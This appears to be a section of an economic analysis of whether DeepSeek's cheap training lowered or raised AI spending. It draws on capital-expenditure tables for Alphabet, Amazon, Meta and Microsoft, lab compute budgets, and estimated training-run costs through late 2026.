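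More use can even leave fewer chips for training. Taboga recounts that Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. A developer in that position has to find more chips, turn customers away or take chips from its research.

A larger market makes it easier to recover the cost of a larger training run, because the final run costs the same whether the model then serves a thousand customers or a million. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier model on OpenRouter lost 96% of its share of revenue in its first year. But total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so the median model still on sale after a year was earning only 8% less in dollars. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share, which also gives each developer a reason to keep training new ones.

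Lower prices alone would not bring in much of the revenue needed for much more expensive training runs. At an elasticity of 1.1, a fourfold efficiency gain raises customers' total spending by only about 15%, and at an elasticity below 1 it reduces their spending. Most of the revenue would have to come from customers who will pay for better models or for new kinds of work.

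## What happened to spending after DeepSeek?

In January 2025, some people predicted that cheap training would make the industry spend less, and others predicted that cheaper AI would make it spend more. By December 2026, companies had published almost two years of accounts since Nvidia's share price fell. The accounts contain evidence on both predictions, but whether spending rose or fell could depend on whether it is measured by technology companies' capital expenditure, AI developers' compute budgets or the cost of a single training run.

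Adding these amounts together would count some chips twice. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 because it rented nearly all its computing power. Its rent helps pay for servers already counted in the capital expenditure of Amazon and other suppliers.

### Capital expenditure

Two of the four biggest spenders had announced their plans before the market fell. Microsoft said on 3 January 2025 that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year ending that June. On 24 January, the last trading day before the fall, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025. Both companies kept their plans when they reported earnings on 29 January. Zuckerberg told analysts that it was probably too early to know what DeepSeek meant for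 infrastructure spending.

The other two announced their plans the following week. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend $75 billion, almost 30% more than analysts had expected, and Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argued that customers spend more in total on a technology when each unit gets cheaper, as they had with cloud computing.

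| Company | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025, early that year | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $52.5 billion | $75 billion | $91 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Amazon | $83 billion | $100 billion | $131 billion | $220 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $60–65 billion | $72 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $80 billion (year to June) | $118 billion | $170 billion |
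| Total | $250 billion | – | $412 billion | $720–740 billion |

The 2026 plans come from Fitzgerald's tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Microsoft's figures for 2024 and 2025 are sums of its quarterly results, because its financial year ends in June.

All four companies spent at least as much as they had planned in early 2025. Together they spent about 65% more in 2025 than in 2024, and their plans for 2026 imply a further rise of 75% to 80%. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion, which Fitzgerald calculates is 84% of what they spent in all of 2024.

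Alphabet repeatedly raised its capital spending plans. In October 2025 it raised its plan for that year to between $91 billion and $93 billion, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). It spent $91.4 billion, according to *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026) reported that analysts had expected $119.5 billion for 2026, but the company announced up to $185 billion. By July it had raised the 2026 plan twice more, and S&P Global (2026) noted that Alphabet expected another increase in 2027.

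Amazon also expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars that year. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

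Nvidia's revenue also grew, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same period a year later, according to Taboga. Nvidia has since announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, about twice the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. It did not have to cut prices to sell so many chips. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, rose from 73.4% to 74.8% over that year.

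Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected large technology companies to cut their budgets were therefore wrong about the next two years. But capital expenditure is weak evidence of how much companies spend on training. Some of it has nothing to do with AI models. Only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to its cloud division. Some of the rest goes to assets that can last for decades, such as data centres, which receive about 35% of Alphabet's technical investment and which the company expects to use for seven to 40 years.

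Much of the capacity is also for serving users. Meta said in October 2026 that Muse, its AI agent, took a lot of computing power to run, and that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. In the same results, it raised the low end of its spending plan by $5 billion. So a company can expect a tenfold efficiency gain and still buy more chips, at least while its product is growing.

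### What the laboratories spend on compute

Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute spending, which include the cost of answering users, rise from about $7 billion in 2024 to $17 billion in 2025 and $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's spending started lower but has grown faster than OpenAI's, which has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

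Anthropic's figures are more reliable than most because the company had to publish accounts before it sold shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, and Tully gives the second quarter, so the first-quarter figure is the difference between the two. The third-quarter revenue comes from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

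| Quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | Nearly $10 billion | $16.8 billion | About $1.70 |

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. By mid-2026 it was earning enough to cover its compute costs twice over. This answers one version of the sceptics' case, that rivals' cheap models would leave frontier developers unable to pay their bills. In the third quarter, however, compute spending grew much faster than revenue. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, and a developer may well pay for capacity before it has found customers for all of it.

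Anthropic has also promised to spend far more. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity and equipment, 70% of which cannot be cancelled. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower total, and Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the part of Tully's total that cannot be cancelled, $441 billion, would cover eleven years of spending at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic's managers evidently expect to need several times as much compute as the company uses now.

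These budgets contradict the prediction that developers would spend less once DeepSeek had shown them how to train efficiently. But they cover more than training. Anthropic's compute expense includes experiments, final training runs and serving customers. The company's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, so it must have needed many more chips just to answer its customers' requests.

### Did single training runs get more expensive?

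OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish what their training runs cost, so the dollar figures for their models are outsiders' estimates, based on compute estimates that are also uncertain.

Epoch AI gives ranges for the number of chips used to train GPT-4.5 and the length of the training run. If each chip has a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, these ranges imply that training used roughly 1.2 to 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Under the same assumptions, Epoch AI's compute estimates for other models can be converted into rough costs at DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour.

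| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $4.6 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2–5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $170–790 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $690 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $92 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $5.8 million |
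| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $8.1 million |

The method gives a training cost of $4.6 million for V3, while DeepSeek's own total was $5.6 million. The method is therefore accurate enough to compare models whose costs differ tenfold or more.

GPT-5 is the sceptics' strongest example. OpenAI trained it with perhaps a ninth to a half of the compute it had used for GPT-4.5 six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was the better model. Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. Reasoning methods were still new, and spending on reinforcement learning improved models more than the same spending on pretraining. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would need more than GPT-4.5.

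OpenAI's total compute spending more than doubled in the year it released GPT-5, so whatever it saved on GPT-5's training run went to experiments, other models or serving users. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had spent something like $690 million on Grok 4, several times any estimate for GPT-4. The cost of the most expensive training run was still rising in 2025, but a leading developer could release a better model without paying for a run that expensive.

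Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of training. For R1, DeepSeek added about 5% to V3's GPU-hours. It reported that post-training V3.2 cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4, its chart showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. This shift probably makes the table's costs too low for the newer models, because GPUs do much less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, as they did for R1.

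Budgets give only a loose idea of what the large American training runs of 2026 cost. If half of a developer's compute goes to research and training, and a tenth of that half goes to final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, then OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 would include $2.5 billion for final runs. Anthropic's $19 billion for the first nine months would include a little under $1 billion. Each sum covers several models. A billion-dollar run at OpenAI is therefore plausible, but the calculation does not show that one took place, and the estimates change in proportion to either assumed share.

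### DeepSeek's later models

In 2025, DeepSeek trained V3 further instead of repeating its full training run. It made V3.1 by training V3 on about 840 billion more tokens, mostly to handle longer texts. It then made V3.2 by training V3.1 on roughly another 945 billion, so that the model could learn a form of attention, the calculation that relates tokens to one another, that needs less computation. DeepSeek published these token counts but not the total cost in dollars.

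V3's figures allow a rough estimate of V3.2's training cost. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens in ordinary pretraining and about 940,000 when it extended V3 to longer texts. At those rates, the additional 1.8 trillion tokens would have cost between $0.6 million and $3.4 million. Adding V3's original run, and reinforcement learning at a tenth of the pretraining cost, brings the total to between $7 million and $10 million. DeepSeek said the reinforcement learning share was above a tenth, so the true cost could be higher. Even so, V3.2 probably cost around a hundredth as much to train as Grok 4, which it nearly matched on Epoch AI's index.

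By 2026 DeepSeek was paying tens of millions of dollars for each frontier training run, up from $5.6 million for V3, according to Tech Buzz China's source. An industry analyst quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) believed DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, three times as many as V3. The analyst expected leading Chinese models to reach 5 trillion to 8 trillion parameters in 2027 and said spending on computing power could rise several times over.

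In 2026, DeepSeek's models stood out mostly for being cheap to use. The testing firm Artificial Analysis estimated that V4-Flash, a small version of DeepSeek's V4 model, cost an average of three cents per benchmark test, compared with $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026). Claude Fable 5 therefore cost about a hundred times as much as V4-Flash, a wider gap than the one that alarmed investors in 2025. But V4-Flash scored at least nine points below the best American models on the firm's index, whereas R1 had been close to the best when it came out.

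Despite its efficiency, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, nine times as much as in the whole of 2025, and raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October. It doubled its target halfway through the fundraising because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and it wanted protection if the AI industry turned out to be a bubble. These details are in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

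Global Times reports that the money is meant for model training, computing infrastructure and hiring, with computing power as the priority. It also mentions earlier reports that DeepSeek was building a large data centre in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek did not comment. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* confirmed from company registration records that the investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China Mobile. State-owned investors provided 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round, so the size of the round may reflect political aims as well as DeepSeek's needs.

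At the 2026 rate of infrastructure spending, 105.5 billion yuan would last more than five years. DeepSeek either plans to spend much faster or is keeping a large reserve, and its reported reasons suggest some of both. Its behaviour fits Liang Wenfeng's 2024 statement that access to chips was the company's main problem. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips partly because it could not buy better ones, and it never argued that 2,048 was enough.

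### Other claims of cheap training

In June 2025 MiniMax announced that it had trained M1, its reasoning model, for about $535,000. Like DeepSeek's later figure for R1, this covers only reinforcement learning, so it is not comparable with the $5.576 million for V3. Before the reinforcement learning, MiniMax trained one of its earlier models on another 7.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that stage took about 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and would have cost nearly $3 million, more than five times the announced figure.

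The sum MiniMax advertised was also less than 0.5% of the $141 million it spent on research compute in the year to September 2025.

In November 2025 an unnamed source told CNBC that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train, a figure similar to DeepSeek's for V3. Moonshot had pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion parameters in use for each token. That takes about 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would cost about $4.1 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, so $4.6 million is believable as the cost of the final training run. But Moonshot's founders said the figure was not official, and that training costs were hard to state because a large part went to research and experiments.

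Both claims suggest that DeepSeek's result was repeatable, and that by late 2025 at least one other Chinese developer could pretrain a strong model for about $5 million, as the sceptics had predicted. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot then used its efficiency to build something larger. Its next big model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as K2, and Moonshot made no similar claim about its cost.

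### Doubts in the autumn of 2026

The spending has made some investors nervous. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October 2026, the worst day in the company's history. The fall erased $500 billion of its market value, not far short of Nvidia's loss in January 2025. Amazon's shares fell about 7% that evening. Chittum reports that both companies had missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and earnings. Investors were also worried about slower growth in Google's search advertising, so data-centre spending was not the only reason for the fall in Alphabet's shares.

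The companies' free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and capital expenditure, is a clearer warning. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Amazon's went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest spenders together had free cash flow of $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They cannot keep increasing capital expenditure at this rate out of their own earnings, so eventually they will have to borrow more, earn more or slow down.

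Some customers are also moving to cheaper models. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. He also cites a 2025 estimate that customers could save about $25 billion a year by using open models wherever those models were good enough. If many customers switched, Anthropic and OpenAI would have less money for training.

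But a company that switches to DeepSeek still needs chips to run the model, so the switch hurts the seller of the expensive model more than it hurts Nvidia, unless the new model also uses much less computing per task. Open models had taken most of the traffic on OpenRouter by July 2026, and the four technology companies went on to spend a record amount that quarter.

These are reasons to doubt that spending can keep growing at this rate, but they are not evidence that it has already fallen. If the companies do cut back in 2027, the cause may be poor returns or expensive borrowing, and a cut for either reason would not prove that efficient training had made large budgets unnecessary.

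### How much did DeepSeek change?

Nobody knows what companies would have spent if DeepSeek had never released V3 or R1. One rough test is whether spending growth changed after the releases. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft increased their combined capital expenditure by roughly 60% in 2024, before most investors had heard of DeepSeek, and by about 65% in 2025. Nvidia's revenue grew 62% in the year to October 2025. If DeepSeek led companies to spend less or more, the effect in the first year was too small to see.

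Spending grew much faster in 2026, when Nvidia's revenue doubled. Efficient models may have contributed by making AI agents affordable. But because the acceleration came well after the January 2025 price cut, better models and the spread of agents are a more natural explanation. Higher chip prices also account for part of the increase, since companies paid more for the same amount of computing.

Executives' statements at the time favour the Jevons argument. Jassy and others told investors that falling costs would increase total demand. But they had already chosen to spend more and had to defend that decision, so they would probably have welcomed any argument that supported it. Zuckerberg may have been more candid when he said it was too early to tell. His company raised its spending anyway, which suggests that the decision did not depend on knowing DeepSeek's implications.

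The prediction of lower spending was wrong about capital expenditure and developers' compute budgets, but it is harder to judge for single training runs. Even a $1 billion run would be less than 0.2% of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, so a sceptic could accept every figure in their accounts and still argue that the largest runs will soon stop growing. GPT-5 gives that argument some support and Grok 4 counts against it. Developers could settle the question by publishing what their runs cost, but they keep those figures secret.
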